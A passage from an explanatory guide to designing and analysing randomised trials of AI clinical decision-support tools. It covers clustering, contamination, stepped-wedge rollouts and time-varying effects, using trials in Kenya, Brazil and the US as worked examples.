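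*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) also sets a minimum of four clusters per arm. Eight clusters can be split into two equal arms in 70 ways, so the most extreme result in either direction has a probability of 2 in 70, or about 0.03, by chance alone. Six clusters can be split in only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation of the arms has a probability of 0.10. The paper advises using well over the minimum, and applying special corrections to the analysis when there are fewer than about 40 clusters.

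ContagionLive (2024) reports on a trial of 40 clinics, 20 using ePOCT+, a decision-support algorithm for treating sick children, and 20 giving usual care. The trial covered more than 44,000 consultations in 11 months. If $\rho$ were 0.02, the consultations would provide as much information as about 1,900 unrelated patients. That would be enough to detect a change of about six percentage points in the use of a drug that half the children receive, but far too few to detect a modest change in a rare outcome.

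Contamination, like clustering, increases the number of cases a trial needs. If a share $c$ of control cases in effect receives the AI, the measured effect shrinks to $1-c$ of its true size, and the trial needs $1/(1-c)^2$ times as many cases to detect it. With a design effect of 2.8, assigning officers requires fewer patients than assigning visits only if assigning visits would leak more than about 40% of the benefit. *Contamination* (Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues, 2021) examines how much leakage an individually randomised trial can tolerate. Hemming and Taljaard add that the allowance for leakage is often much smaller than the design effect, and recommend assigning the smallest unit that contamination permits.

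A larger trial can detect a diluted effect, but the estimate will still be too small. In Kenya, roughly half of the improvement carried over to officers' first drafts, so assigning visits at random would have hidden much of the tool's effect.

### The trial that assigned officers

Agweyu and colleagues chose to assign officers because they judged that an officer could not realistically switch the tool's influence on and off between patients. Each officer stayed in the same arm on every shift. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who telephoned them 3 and 14 days later knew which arm the patients were in.

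The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used the AI.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
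|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 patients (0.3%) | 17 patients (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Reviewers' rating of the diagnosis | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Reviewers' rating of the treatment plan | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Reviewers' rating of the notes' completeness | | | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
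| Correct antibiotic use in feverish patients | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension in adults | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool when the outcome is treatment failure, and a ratio above 1 favours it when the outcome is the reviewers' ratings. The reviewers rated a sample of 2,000 visits.

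The same reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so, 40 as neutral and 42 as bad. Of the bad ones, 11 were plainly unsafe and inappropriate. A review of red alerts can't show how often the tool missed a serious problem, because a miss produces no red alert. The earlier study gives some examples of misses from its safety reports. In one, an officer prescribed an unsuitable drug in the first trimester of pregnancy, and the tool didn't suggest a safer one.

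Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to have 80% power to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.006. If $\rho$ had been 0.02, the trial would have had only about a 66% chance of detecting even a halving. The trial's confidence interval suggests that the assumption was reasonable, because it is about as wide as one would expect with a design effect of 1.4. This check is rough, since the adjustment for clinics also affects the width. The control arm's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly as planned, although the researchers attribute the imprecision partly to a lower failure rate than they expected. The larger problem was the size of the planned effect, because a tool whose advice officers are free to ignore is unlikely to halve treatment failure.

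### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The odds of treatment failure were 8% higher with the tool before adjustment for clinic and officer, and 23% lower after it. If the tool really lowered the odds by 23%, about 2.8% of the patients in the AI arm would have had a treatment failure without it, compared with 2.0% of the controls. That would mean the patients in the AI arm were at considerably higher risk from the start, and it is unclear whether the uneven spread across clinics can account for so large a difference.

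The imbalance went well beyond the one clinic that supplied nearly a quarter of the AI arm. Pipeline clinic, for example, supplied 90 patients to the AI arm and 585 to the control arm. Eight of the 16 clinics made up a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm. Together they supplied 70% of the AI arm but 32% of the control arm.

Agweyu and colleagues do not report failures by clinic, so the split of failures between the two groups of clinics in the table below is hypothetical. The patient numbers and the bottom row are real.

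| | With AI Consult | Without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics with a larger share of the AI arm | 88 of 3,291 (2.7%) | 52 of 1,511 (3.4%) | 0.77 |
| Other eight clinics | 14 of 1,402 (1.0%) | 42 of 3,143 (1.3%) | 0.74 |
| All clinics | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 1.08 |

In this example, the tool does better in both groups of clinics but worse overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. It arises because most of the AI arm's patients come from the clinics where failure is more common. Failure would have to be about two and a half times as common in those clinics as in the others to produce the full reversal. That difference is large but not implausible, since the clinics serve different populations and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* found notable variation in error rates between them.

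A few busy officers could have produced the same reversal, because the adjusted analysis gives an officer with many patients less weight than a simple count would. If two or three busy officers with the tool happened to have many failures, they would raise the raw failure rate more than the adjusted one. Using odds ratios does not explain the reversal, because the adjusted difference in risk also favours the tool, at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

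Of the trial's 16 clinic-by-clinic estimates, 14 favour the tool, which gives some support to the uneven spread as the explanation. But there were only about 12 failures per clinic, and the statistical model pulls such uncertain estimates towards the overall average, so the clinics' results look more alike than they are. The uneven spread is still the most likely explanation, and a table of failures by clinic and arm would largely settle whether it is correct.

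Much of this was avoidable. Agweyu and colleagues assigned officers in blocks of four, six or eight, which keeps the arms similar in size across the trial but can leave one clinic with mostly officers using AI and another with mostly controls. Hemming and Taljaard recommend considering designs that balance the arms on important characteristics such as location. The earlier study did this by giving the tool to half the officers within each clinic. Even so, clinics in one part of Nairobi accounted for 43% of the visits with AI and 34% of those without, so balancing the number of officers doesn't fully balance the number of patients.

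### How the tool leaked between arms

Contamination is common, but researchers seldom measure it. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) covered 234 articles on mental health trials. Contamination usually happened because staff gave the new treatment to controls or because people in different arms talked to each other. Only 23 trials measured what share of the control arm had received the treatment. The median share was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%.

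The Kenyan trial shows how this happens in a clinic. In 306 consultations, the patient saw officers from both arms. Agweyu and colleagues attribute these to shift changes, follow-up reviews, patients' preferences and the ordinary constraints of a busy clinic. A temporary error in the records system also gave some control officers access to AI Consult, which led to 45 recorded violations before staff corrected the error. Officers in the same building could talk about their cases, and nobody could measure how much of the AI's advice they passed on.

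The trial had some protection against all this. AI Consult appeared only when an officer in the AI arm logged in, and each officer saw patients alone in a separate consulting room. Magill and colleagues found that other trials had used similar measures, such as having each clinician give only one treatment or separating the arms in space or time. A clinic could also arrange its shifts so that officers hand over patients only to colleagues in the same arm.

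The earlier study gives some idea of how much informal talk matters. One officer reported that better notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". The notes of officers without the tool grew from about 400 to 490 characters over the study, although the clinics' other efforts to improve quality might explain that. The share of their visits that began with a hidden red alert did not fall, so they seem to have written more without avoiding more of the problems that the AI looks for. This suggests that little of its clinical advice reached them. The check was possible only because the tool ran silently for these officers. In the later trial, the researchers switched it off for controls, so they could not repeat the check.

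### Intention to treat, and when leakage misleads

An *intention-to-treat* analysis counts every patient in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever happened afterwards. A control officer who gets the AI by accident remains a control. Moving that officer to the AI arm would undo the random assignment, because officers who notice and use an unexpected feature may be more curious or more careful than those who don't. The analysis therefore estimates the effect of giving officers the tool, even if some ignore it. This is usually the effect that matters to a clinic deciding whether to install the tool.

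Agweyu and colleagues say their main analysis was intention-to-treat and kept patients managed by officers from the wrong arm. But their flow chart shows that they removed the 306 shared consultations before counting the patients in each arm. They also removed 254 in which a patient saw several officers from the same arm, although those patients had no mixed exposure. Patients who see more than one officer may well be sicker than average. The trial recorded only 196 failures, so dropping 560 consultations could have affected the result. They could have avoided the problem by counting each patient in the arm of the first officer they saw.

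The researchers also ran a *per-protocol* analysis, which leaves out cases that departed from the plan. It gave the same odds ratio of 0.77, but this is weak reassurance because it left out only 33 more control patients, one of whom had a treatment failure. Missing outcomes are also a concern, because the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm, a difference of 32, while the arms differed by only eight failures.

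Leakage usually shrinks the measured effect because it gives some controls the benefit of the treatment. The 45 violations involved about 1% of control consultations, so even if the tool helped those patients as much as it helped the AI arm, they would have reduced the measured effect by only about 1%. Hemming and Taljaard note that when researchers can measure who received the treatment, they can also estimate its effect on people who follow their assignment. The simplest method is to divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference between the arms in the share who received the treatment. Researchers can't use this correction for leakage they can't measure, such as advice overheard in a corridor.

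Leakage can also exaggerate an effect. According to *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, uneven contamination can bias the estimate in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the AI often advises officers to withhold antibiotics, and a control officer who hears about this withholds them from a child who needs them. The control arm then does worse than it would have without leakage, so the AI looks better than it is. Hemming and Taljaard also mention that people in the control arm may be disappointed at missing out, which could lead them to make less effort.

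Even when leakage only shrinks the effect, it can make a trial's conclusion too favourable. A non-inferiority trial such as MASAI succeeds by showing that one arm is not much worse than the other, and leakage makes this easier to show because it makes the arms more alike. Leakage can also hide harm. Agweyu and colleagues argue that any remaining contamination would have moved their result towards no difference, but this means the trial might have missed a harm just as it might have missed a benefit.

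### Better notes without measurably better health

Both studies at these clinics found better recorded decisions, and the earlier one found 16% fewer diagnostic errors. But eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the earlier study's AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.23$). Fewer than four in ten patients answered.

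Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, explains that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. In the earlier study, the tool prevented a treatment error in about 7 of every 100 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, which is only a guess, the tool would prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 visits. Reviewers can detect the change in errors from a few thousand records, but detecting the change in failures would require many times as many patients.

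Reviewers who see only the notes may also overestimate the change in care. Agweyu and colleagues explain that officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so the notes could improve more than the treatment did. The trial's results are partly consistent with this, since the reviewers' ratings improved but correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of hypertension did not. However, the antibiotic comparison covered only 315 feverish patients and could have missed a real improvement. Prescribing probably did change somewhat, because spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient in an analysis that the researchers added afterwards. The AI cost 4 cents per patient.

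Some outcome measures can make good care look worse. In the earlier study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medication later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received something inappropriate. The researchers suspect that patients care about getting the medicine they expect, whether or not they need it. If an AI persuades an officer to withhold an unnecessary antibiotic, the patient may be more likely to visit another clinic, and that visit could easily count as a failure in a trial. A 14-day limit also misses slower benefits. Most of the benefit of diagnosing the boy's heart defect early would come long after two weeks.

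The clinics also promoted the tool differently in the two studies. During the main part of the earlier study, managers coached officers, praised those who used the tool well and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. Treatment errors were 13% lower with the tool in that period but only 4% lower in the preceding month, before this effort began and while the clinics were still fixing technical problems. The later trial had no such incentives, so its estimate is a better guide for a clinic that simply installs the tool, while the earlier estimate is more relevant to one that also encourages officers to use it.

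### Why a trial might need more than 100,000 patients

For an outcome with probability $p_0$ in the control arm and $p_1$ in the AI arm, a trial with 80% power needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_0-p_1)^2} \times \text{design effect}$$

patients in each arm. The difference between the arms appears squared in the denominator, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the trial. The table below applies the formula to the Kenyan control rates.

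| Outcome and control rate | Reduction to detect | Total patients, no clustering | Total patients, design effect 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2.0% | 50% | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% | 23% | 26,000 | 39,000 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% | 10% | 146,000 | 219,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death, 0.37% | 25% | 120,000 | 180,000 |

A trial could therefore confirm a 23% reduction in treatment failure with about 39,000 patients, four times as many as the Kenyan trial had. Agweyu and colleagues give a figure of more than 100,000 for rare events such as hospitalisation and death. It comes from calculations two outside academics made when the team was considering enlarging the trial, which it decided not to do. Mateen gave NPR a figure of 139,000 while discussing treatment failures. That is far more than a 23% reduction would require, but would make sense for a reduction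 of about 10%.

A trial would need more officers to detect a 23% reduction, which takes as much information as 26,000 unrelated patients would provide. Each extra patient per officer raises the design effect, so with the correlation that Agweyu and colleagues assumed, 103 officers could never provide the information of more than about 18,000 unrelated patients, however long the trial ran.

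## How does a stepped-wedge rollout work, and when does it mislead?

A health service that plans to give every site an AI system can turn the rollout into a trial. In a *stepped-wedge trial*, all clusters (here, the sites) start without the AI and switch to it at different times, in random order. Every site has the AI by the end, so managers who would refuse to leave half their sites without it may still agree to take part. This doesn't settle whether the wait is fair to patients at the last sites. But most of the data without the AI come from early in the trial and most of the data with it come from late, so anything else that changed in the meantime can look like an effect of the AI.

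### Four sites and five periods

Suppose overseers at four sites make 20 errors in every 100 cases. Errors fall by one per 100 cases each period at every site, perhaps because of better training, and the new configuration removes another two. One site switches to the new configuration at the start of each period after the first. The numbers in bold are errors with the AI.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
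|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 20 | **17** | **16** | **15** | **14** |
| Site B | 20 | 19 | **16** | **15** | **14** |
| Site C | 20 | 19 | 18 | **15** | **14** |
| Site D | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | **14** |

The ten cells with the AI average 15 errors and the ten without it average 19. Pooling them makes the AI appear to remove four errors, twice its true effect. The cells with the AI come from two periods later on average, and general improvement over that time accounts for the extra two errors.

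Comparing sites within the same period gives the right answer. In period 2, site A has 17 errors and the others have 19. In period 3 the figures are 16 and 18, and in period 4 they are 15 and 17. The difference is two errors each time.

Time trends can make an intervention look better or worse than it is. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Livorsi, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a human check that involved no AI. Specialists at ten US hospitals reviewed patients' antibiotics shortly before discharge. After a 24-week baseline, the hospitals started the reviews one at a time, two weeks apart. Patients who went home with antibiotics had 7.1 days of them before the reviews began and 7.6 days afterwards, which made the reviews appear to lengthen treatment by half a day. Adjusting for hospital and period reduced the difference to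 0.02 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 days shorter to 0.53 days longer.

### The standard model

Most analyses use some version of a model that Hussey and Hughes published in 2007. For case $k$ at site $i$ in period $j$, the outcome is

$$Y_{ijk} = \mu + \beta_j + \delta X_{ij} + \alpha_i + \epsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average outcome in the first period, $\beta_j$ is the change since then that all sites share, and $\alpha_i$ is the lasting difference between site $i$ and the average site. $X_{ij}$ is 1 if site $i$ has the new configuration in period $j$ and 0 if not, so $\delta$ is the treatment effect. $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is the variation between individual cases. In the grid, $\mu$ is 20, $\beta_j$ falls from 0 to −4, every $\alpha_i$ is 0 and $\delta$ is −2.

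The site term lets the model compare each site with its own past as well as with other sites, so period 5 is useful even though every site has the AI by then. Site D's errors fall by three points when it switches, while errors at the other sites fall by one, so the model attributes the extra two points to the AI.

The period term removes a trend only if all sites share it. If a new manager improves site A alone just after its switch, the estimated effect of the AI will include that improvement. When many sites switch in random order, such coincidences tend to cancel out, but with four sites, one can dominate the result.

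### When the effect changes after the switch

The standard model also assumes that the AI has its full effect from the first period after the switch and keeps it. Overseers may instead need months to learn which outputs to trust. They may also develop *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore an AI's warnings after seeing many of them.

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what the standard model estimates in such cases. If $\delta(s)$ is the effect in the $s$-th period after the switch, the expected estimate is a weighted sum of $\delta(1)$, $\delta(2)$ and so on. The weights add up to one, but some of them can be negative. They depend on the number of steps and on

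$$\phi = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between sites, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between cases at the same site and $n$ is the number of cases per site per period. With an intracluster correlation of 0.02 and 49 cases per site per period, $\phi$ is 0.5. The weights for the four-site grid are then 0.9, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.15. The table applies them to three patterns.

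| Errors removed in the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th periods after the switch | True average | Standard model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 |

When the benefit grows over time, the statistical model estimates that the AI adds errors, even though the AI doesn't add errors in any period. When the benefit fades, the estimate is larger than the effect in any period. Adding more sites would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

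The error arises because the model uses sites that have already switched to estimate the general trend. In the second row, where the AI's benefit grows over time, site D's errors fall by one point when it switches in period 5. That fall is all general improvement, because the AI has no effect in its first period at a site. Errors at sites A, B and C fall by two points, one from the general improvement and one from the AI's growing benefit. The model treats the full two points as the general trend, so switching appears to have made site D's errors higher than they would otherwise have been.

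Kenny and colleagues reanalysed two real trials, neither of which involved AI. The first withdrew weekend services from 12 Australian hospital wards. The estimated increase in patients' length of stay was about 12% with the standard model and about 26% with a model that let the effect vary with time since the switch. The second tested a Washington State policy of treating infected patients' sexual partners without examining them first. The odds ratio for infection was 0.95 with the standard model, a slight benefit, and 1.17 with the flexible one, a slight harm. Both confidence intervals included 1, which means no effect, so the trial doesn't show whether the policy reduced or increased infections.

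### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each period since the switch instead of the single effect $\delta$. Researchers can then average these effects, or report the last one if they care about long-term use. They should choose in advance, because the two results differ if the effect grows or fades.

This flexibility makes the estimates much less precise. In the reanalysed trials, the confidence interval for the average effect was 1.7 times as wide as the standard model's in Australia and 2.4 times as wide in Washington (on a logarithmic scale). Making up for that would take roughly three to six times as much data. The long-term effect is especially uncertain because few sites use the AI long enough to show it. In the four-site grid, only site A reaches a fourth period with the AI.

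Researchers can recover some precision by assuming that the effect levels off after a certain number of periods, which lets them pool the later data. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) also considers a model that treats the effect in each period as a random deviation from an overall mean. Researchers can also keep collecting data after the last site has switched. In simulations by Kenny and colleagues, one or two extra periods considerably improved estimates of the long-term effect but hardly improved those of the average effect.

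A trial can also exclude data from a *transition period* after each switch, while staff install the system and learn to use it. This works if the effect has settled by the end of that period. It would not fix the example in which the benefit grows in every period, because the benefit would still be growing after the transition.

Kenny and colleagues recommend against using the standard model for a trial's main analysis unless there is good reason to expect an immediate effect. Trials of human oversight will usually have no such reason, because learning when to override an AI takes practice.

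### LuAna: chest X-rays in nine Brazilian cities

*AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (Bueno da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a stepped-wedge trial of LuAna, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays developed in partnership with Brazil's Ministry of Health. The overseers are general practitioners and other non-radiologist doctors. Data collection began in January 2026, and the researchers expected to publish results by January 2027.

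The clusters are nine cities, divided into three batches so that they don't all have to be ready at once. All start without the AI, and the cities in each batch switch to it in random order, at monthly intervals. The plan has ten periods. Before the switch, a doctor reads an X-ray and records whether it shows certain abnormalities, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. After the switch, the doctor first does the same, then sees the AI's probabilities and a heatmap of suspicious areas, and can revise the reading.

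Two chest radiologists who see neither the doctor's reading nor the AI's output decide what each X-ray shows, and a more senior one settles disagreements. The main outcome is whether the doctor correctly identifies any of five types of abnormality. The trial records the doctor's reading before and after the doctor sees the AI's output, so the two readings of the same X-ray can also be compared without distortion from time trends, though this comparison includes the benefit of looking twice. The trial doesn't measure patients' health, and the doctor sees the AI's output only after deciding how to manage the patient.

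The researchers calculated the sample size needed for 80% power to detect a rise in correct readings from 67% to 77%. They give an average cluster size of 37, which presumably means 37 X-rays per city per month. If it meant 37 per city in total, the nine cities would provide only 333 X-rays, about half as many as a trial would need even if it assigned each X-ray at random. At 37 per month, they would provide up to 3,330.

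The calculation assumes an intracluster correlation between 0.001 and 0.003. Even the higher value implies that the cities' true rates of correct readings typically differ from the average by less than three percentage points. That seems optimistic for a country as varied as Brazil, where some places use printed films and others use digital screens.

The planned analysis includes terms for the AI, calendar time, time since the switch and batch, and a random term for each city. Including time since the switch allows the effect to change with practice, which the standard model doesn't. But if that term is a straight line starting at zero, the coefficient for the AI estimates its effect on the day of the switch, before anyone has practised. An estimate of the average effect over the trial has to combine both terms.

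Bueno da Silva and colleagues give several reasons for the design. Every city eventually gets a tool that earlier evidence suggests is useful, and switching in steps suits a health system that could not install it everywhere at once. They also expect that comparing each city with itself will increase statistical power, and they say that repeated measurements let them adjust for trends. The practical reasons are good, but adjusting for trends is an advantage only over a simple before-and-after study, not over a trial that runs both arms at the same time.

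### Two completed trials

Stepped-wedge trials of AI are still uncommon. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials and classified the designs of 50, none as stepped-wedge.

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a stepped-wedge trial with the same grid as above. Four children's emergency departments tested a machine-learning tool that warned staff when a child was at high risk of septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection. The trial lasted five periods of ten weeks. According to the registry entry on trials.co, no department had the tool in the first period, and one more department started using it in each later period.

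Of about 200,000 visits, 1,331 involved suspected sepsis and met the criteria. The main outcome was whether the child received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of sepsis being suspected. This happened for 39.0% of children with the tool and 38.9% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.88.

That interval is very wide. If 39% of children get prompt treatment without the tool, the true figure with it could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%, so the result is weak evidence that the tool made no difference. Assigning about 260 children individually, in the same proportions, would have given a similar interval, so clustering and the adjustments removed roughly four-fifths of the trial's information.

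The departments had the tool in half of the site-periods, but 979 of the 1,331 children were in the AI arm. Perhaps the busier departments switched early. The warnings may also have led staff to suspect sepsis in more children, which is more worrying because the two arms would then contain different kinds of patients. Counting every child who arrived with a fever, whether or not anyone suspected sepsis, would have avoided that problem.

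Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, found a clearer effect with only 243 patients. Four hospitals in the Houston area introduced software that looks for a blocked large artery on brain scans of suspected stroke patients. It alerts the care team on their phones, where they can also view the scan and message each other. The main outcome was the time from a patient's arrival to the start of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot. The researchers did not assign the software patient by patient because staff who were unsure whether to expect an alert might have treated patients less safely.

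Thrombectomy started 11.2 minutes sooner with the software (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2 minutes), after adjustment for hospital and for patients' age, sex and stroke severity. This main analysis did not adjust for time. In the four-site grid, that omission would have left part of the general trend in the estimate. Adding a term for months since the start gave almost the same estimate, 11.3 minutes, but a wider interval, 0.5 to 22.1 minutes. Treatment times showed no clear trend within either arm, so a general improvement probably doesn't explain the result.

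The order of the hospitals was only partly random because the researchers put the academic hospital last, as it had many trainees to prepare. That left six possible orders for the other three. A test based only on the random order could therefore not give a $p$-value below one in six. The much smaller value in the paper depends on the statistical model being right. Switching clinicians individually makes far more orders possible. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Considers Impact of New Digital Technologies* (2026) describes a 24-week trial in Wisconsin that did this with 66 clinicians and an AI system that writes their notes.

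The Houston researchers also set aside two weeks after each switch as a transition, but counted the nine patients from those periods as treated without the AI. If installing the system briefly slowed everyone down, counting these patients that way would exaggerate the AI's benefit. Leaving them out would have been better, though nine patients are too few to account for the whole effect.

Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but this comparison did not adjust for hospital or date. An 11-minute gain is unlikely to save so many lives, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues found no clear difference in disability after 90 days. They suggest that patients in the AI arm may have had somewhat less dangerous strokes.

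### When the AI changes during the trial

A stepped-wedge trial often lasts a year or more, and the AI's developer may release a new version before the trial ends. The simplest solution is to use the same version throughout. The LuAna researchers will not change the models or their thresholds once recruitment starts. The thresholds are part of the configuration, so they need to stay fixed too. LuAna reports signs of tuberculosis at a probability of 0.4 and a collapsed lung only at 0.8, and lowering the collapsed-lung threshold would give doctors more alarms from the same model.

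Freezing the model is harder when a company hosts it and can update or retire it. The trial then needs a record of every update, with its date and the sites it reached. For example, *Baseline AI Economic Literacy and Enacted Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an observational study at two Romanian cancer centres, records that a documentation assistant went from version 5.1 to 5.2 in September 2025 and that the update did not change the types of event the researchers were logging.

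Suppose that at the start of period 4 in the four-site grid, every site with the AI receives an update that raises the AI's effect from two points to four. The standard model estimates the effect at 2.6 points, a weighted average that is wrong for both versions. If researchers know the date of the update, they can estimate each version's effect separately, but the estimate for the new version depends heavily on site D, the only site still without the AI in period 4. If the update arrives in period 5 instead, when all four sites have the AI, researchers cannot separate its effect from anything else that happened in that period.

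Kenny and colleagues assume that the effect depends only on time since the switch, so their remedies don't cover an update that reaches all sites at once. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) also addresses effects that vary with calendar time. Another option, for a trial with enough sites, is to introduce the new version in random order, as a second stepped rollout.

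After the trial, a hospital will often have to decide whether to adopt a successor to the tested model. Running the successor silently on the trial's cases shows which outputs would change, but not how overseers would respond to them. Even if overseers behave exactly as before, their checks may now add more errors than they remove. For example, if overseers correct 60% of errors and spoil 3% of good outputs, replacing a model that errs on 10% of cases with one that errs on 4% cuts the combined error rate from 6.7% to about 4.5%. That is still slightly higher than the new model's 4% error rate without oversight.

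In this example, people and AI together perform better with the successor, so a finding that the AI helps people would still hold, but a finding that people help the AI would not. Organisations should repeat the comparison with AI alone whenever a new model makes substantially fewer errors.

### Stepped-wedge or parallel?

The main alternative is a parallel cluster trial, in which half the sites get the AI at the start and the rest go without it until the end. *Evaluation of a clinical decision rule to guide antibiotic prescription in children*, on a stepped-wedge trial in eight Dutch hospitals, justifies the design partly on the ground that it generally needs a smaller sample. Whether it does depends on how much the sites differ and how many cases each one supplies. For a design with four sites and five periods, Hussey and Hughes's model implies that

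$$\frac{\text{variance of the stepped-wedge estimate}}{\text{variance of the parallel estimate}} = \frac{2}{1+3r}, \qquad r = \frac{n\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $n$ is again the number of cases per site per period and $\rho$ is the intracluster correlation. If sites hardly differ, $r$ is close to zero and the stepped-wedge trial needs twice as many sites, because in most periods it splits them unevenly between the arms or has them all in one arm. If sites differ a lot, it needs fewer, because it compares each site partly with itself. With $\rho = 0.02$, the two designs are equally precise at about 16 cases per site per period. At 50 cases, the stepped-wedge trial needs only half as many sites.

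The same reasoning casts doubt on the gain in power expected for LuAna. With nine cities and ten periods, and ignoring the batches, the stepped-wedge design becomes more precise than a parallel trial at about 42 X-rays per city per month if $\rho$ is 0.003, and at about 125 if it is 0.001. The plan has 37, so by the researchers' own assumptions a parallel trial would have been at least as precise. If the cities differ more than the researchers assume, with a correlation of 0.02, the stepped-wedge design would need only about a third as many cities as a parallel trial.

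These calculations assume a constant effect. Letting the effect vary with time since the switch can eliminate the whole saving, as the wider intervals in Kenny and colleagues' reanalyses suggest. A parallel trial avoids this problem because it compares sites with and without the AI in every period, so it can show directly how the effect grows or fades.

A parallel trial is also less exposed to outside events. An epidemic that affects all sites equally affects both arms equally. In a stepped-wedge trial, the same epidemic mostly affects one arm, and the analysis relies on the period terms to remove its effect.

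The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia shows how much a result can depend on the statistical model. It tested a sepsis alert, based on a simple rule rather than machine learning, on wards in five hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021, according to Critical Care Reviews. The Covid-19 pandemic began during the trial, and the researchers lengthened two periods and dropped data from wards that had become intensive care units. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the alert arm had Covid-19, compared with 5.2% in the control arm.

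With the alert, 3.2% of patients died in hospital, compared with 3.1% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% interval 7% to 23% lower). The adjusted figure is probably closer to the truth, since the alert arm had more patients with Covid-19. But a period term assumes that the pandemic raised the risk equally on every ward, and some wards surely received more Covid-19 patients than others. The trial had over 60,000 patients, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about the model rather than chance.

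Ordinary delays can also disrupt the schedule. *Leveraging electronic medical records to evaluate a computerized decision support system* describes a trial on 134 wards in five German hospitals. Because of legal difficulties, two of the hospitals had to start late and shorten their steps from two months to one and a half.

The parallel design is usually safer if an organisation can leave half its sites without the AI throughout the trial. The stepped-wedge design makes more sense when the organisation will install the AI everywhere regardless, has few sites with many cases each, and expects the effect to settle quickly.

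A trial can also switch the AI on and off repeatedly. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan to do this with fracture-detection software at emergency departments and minor injury units in four British hospital groups. Each site is randomly assigned to start with the software on or off, then alternates every month for six months. This lets each site serve as its own control without putting all its AI months at the end, as a stepped-wedge rollout does. The weakness is that doctors, like the Kenyan officers, may retain what they learned from the software in the months when it is off.

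## How can a trial detect that overseers change with repeated use of AI?

Overseers who have worked with an AI for months may respond to it differently than they did in the first week. Automation bias may grow if the AI is usually right, and repeated pointless warnings may cause alert fatigue. People can also learn which outputs to trust, which is often called *calibrated reliance*.

Each change affects how often an overseer's decision agrees with the AI's:

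| Change in the overseer | Agreement when the AI is right | Agreement when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | Rises | Rises |
| Growing alert fatigue | Falls | Falls |
| Better calibration | Rises | Falls |

If overseers override the AI less often over time, they may have stopped checking its outputs, or they may have learned that it is usually right. To find out which, researchers need to count overrides of right and wrong outputs separately, which means knowing the right answer for at least a sample of cases.

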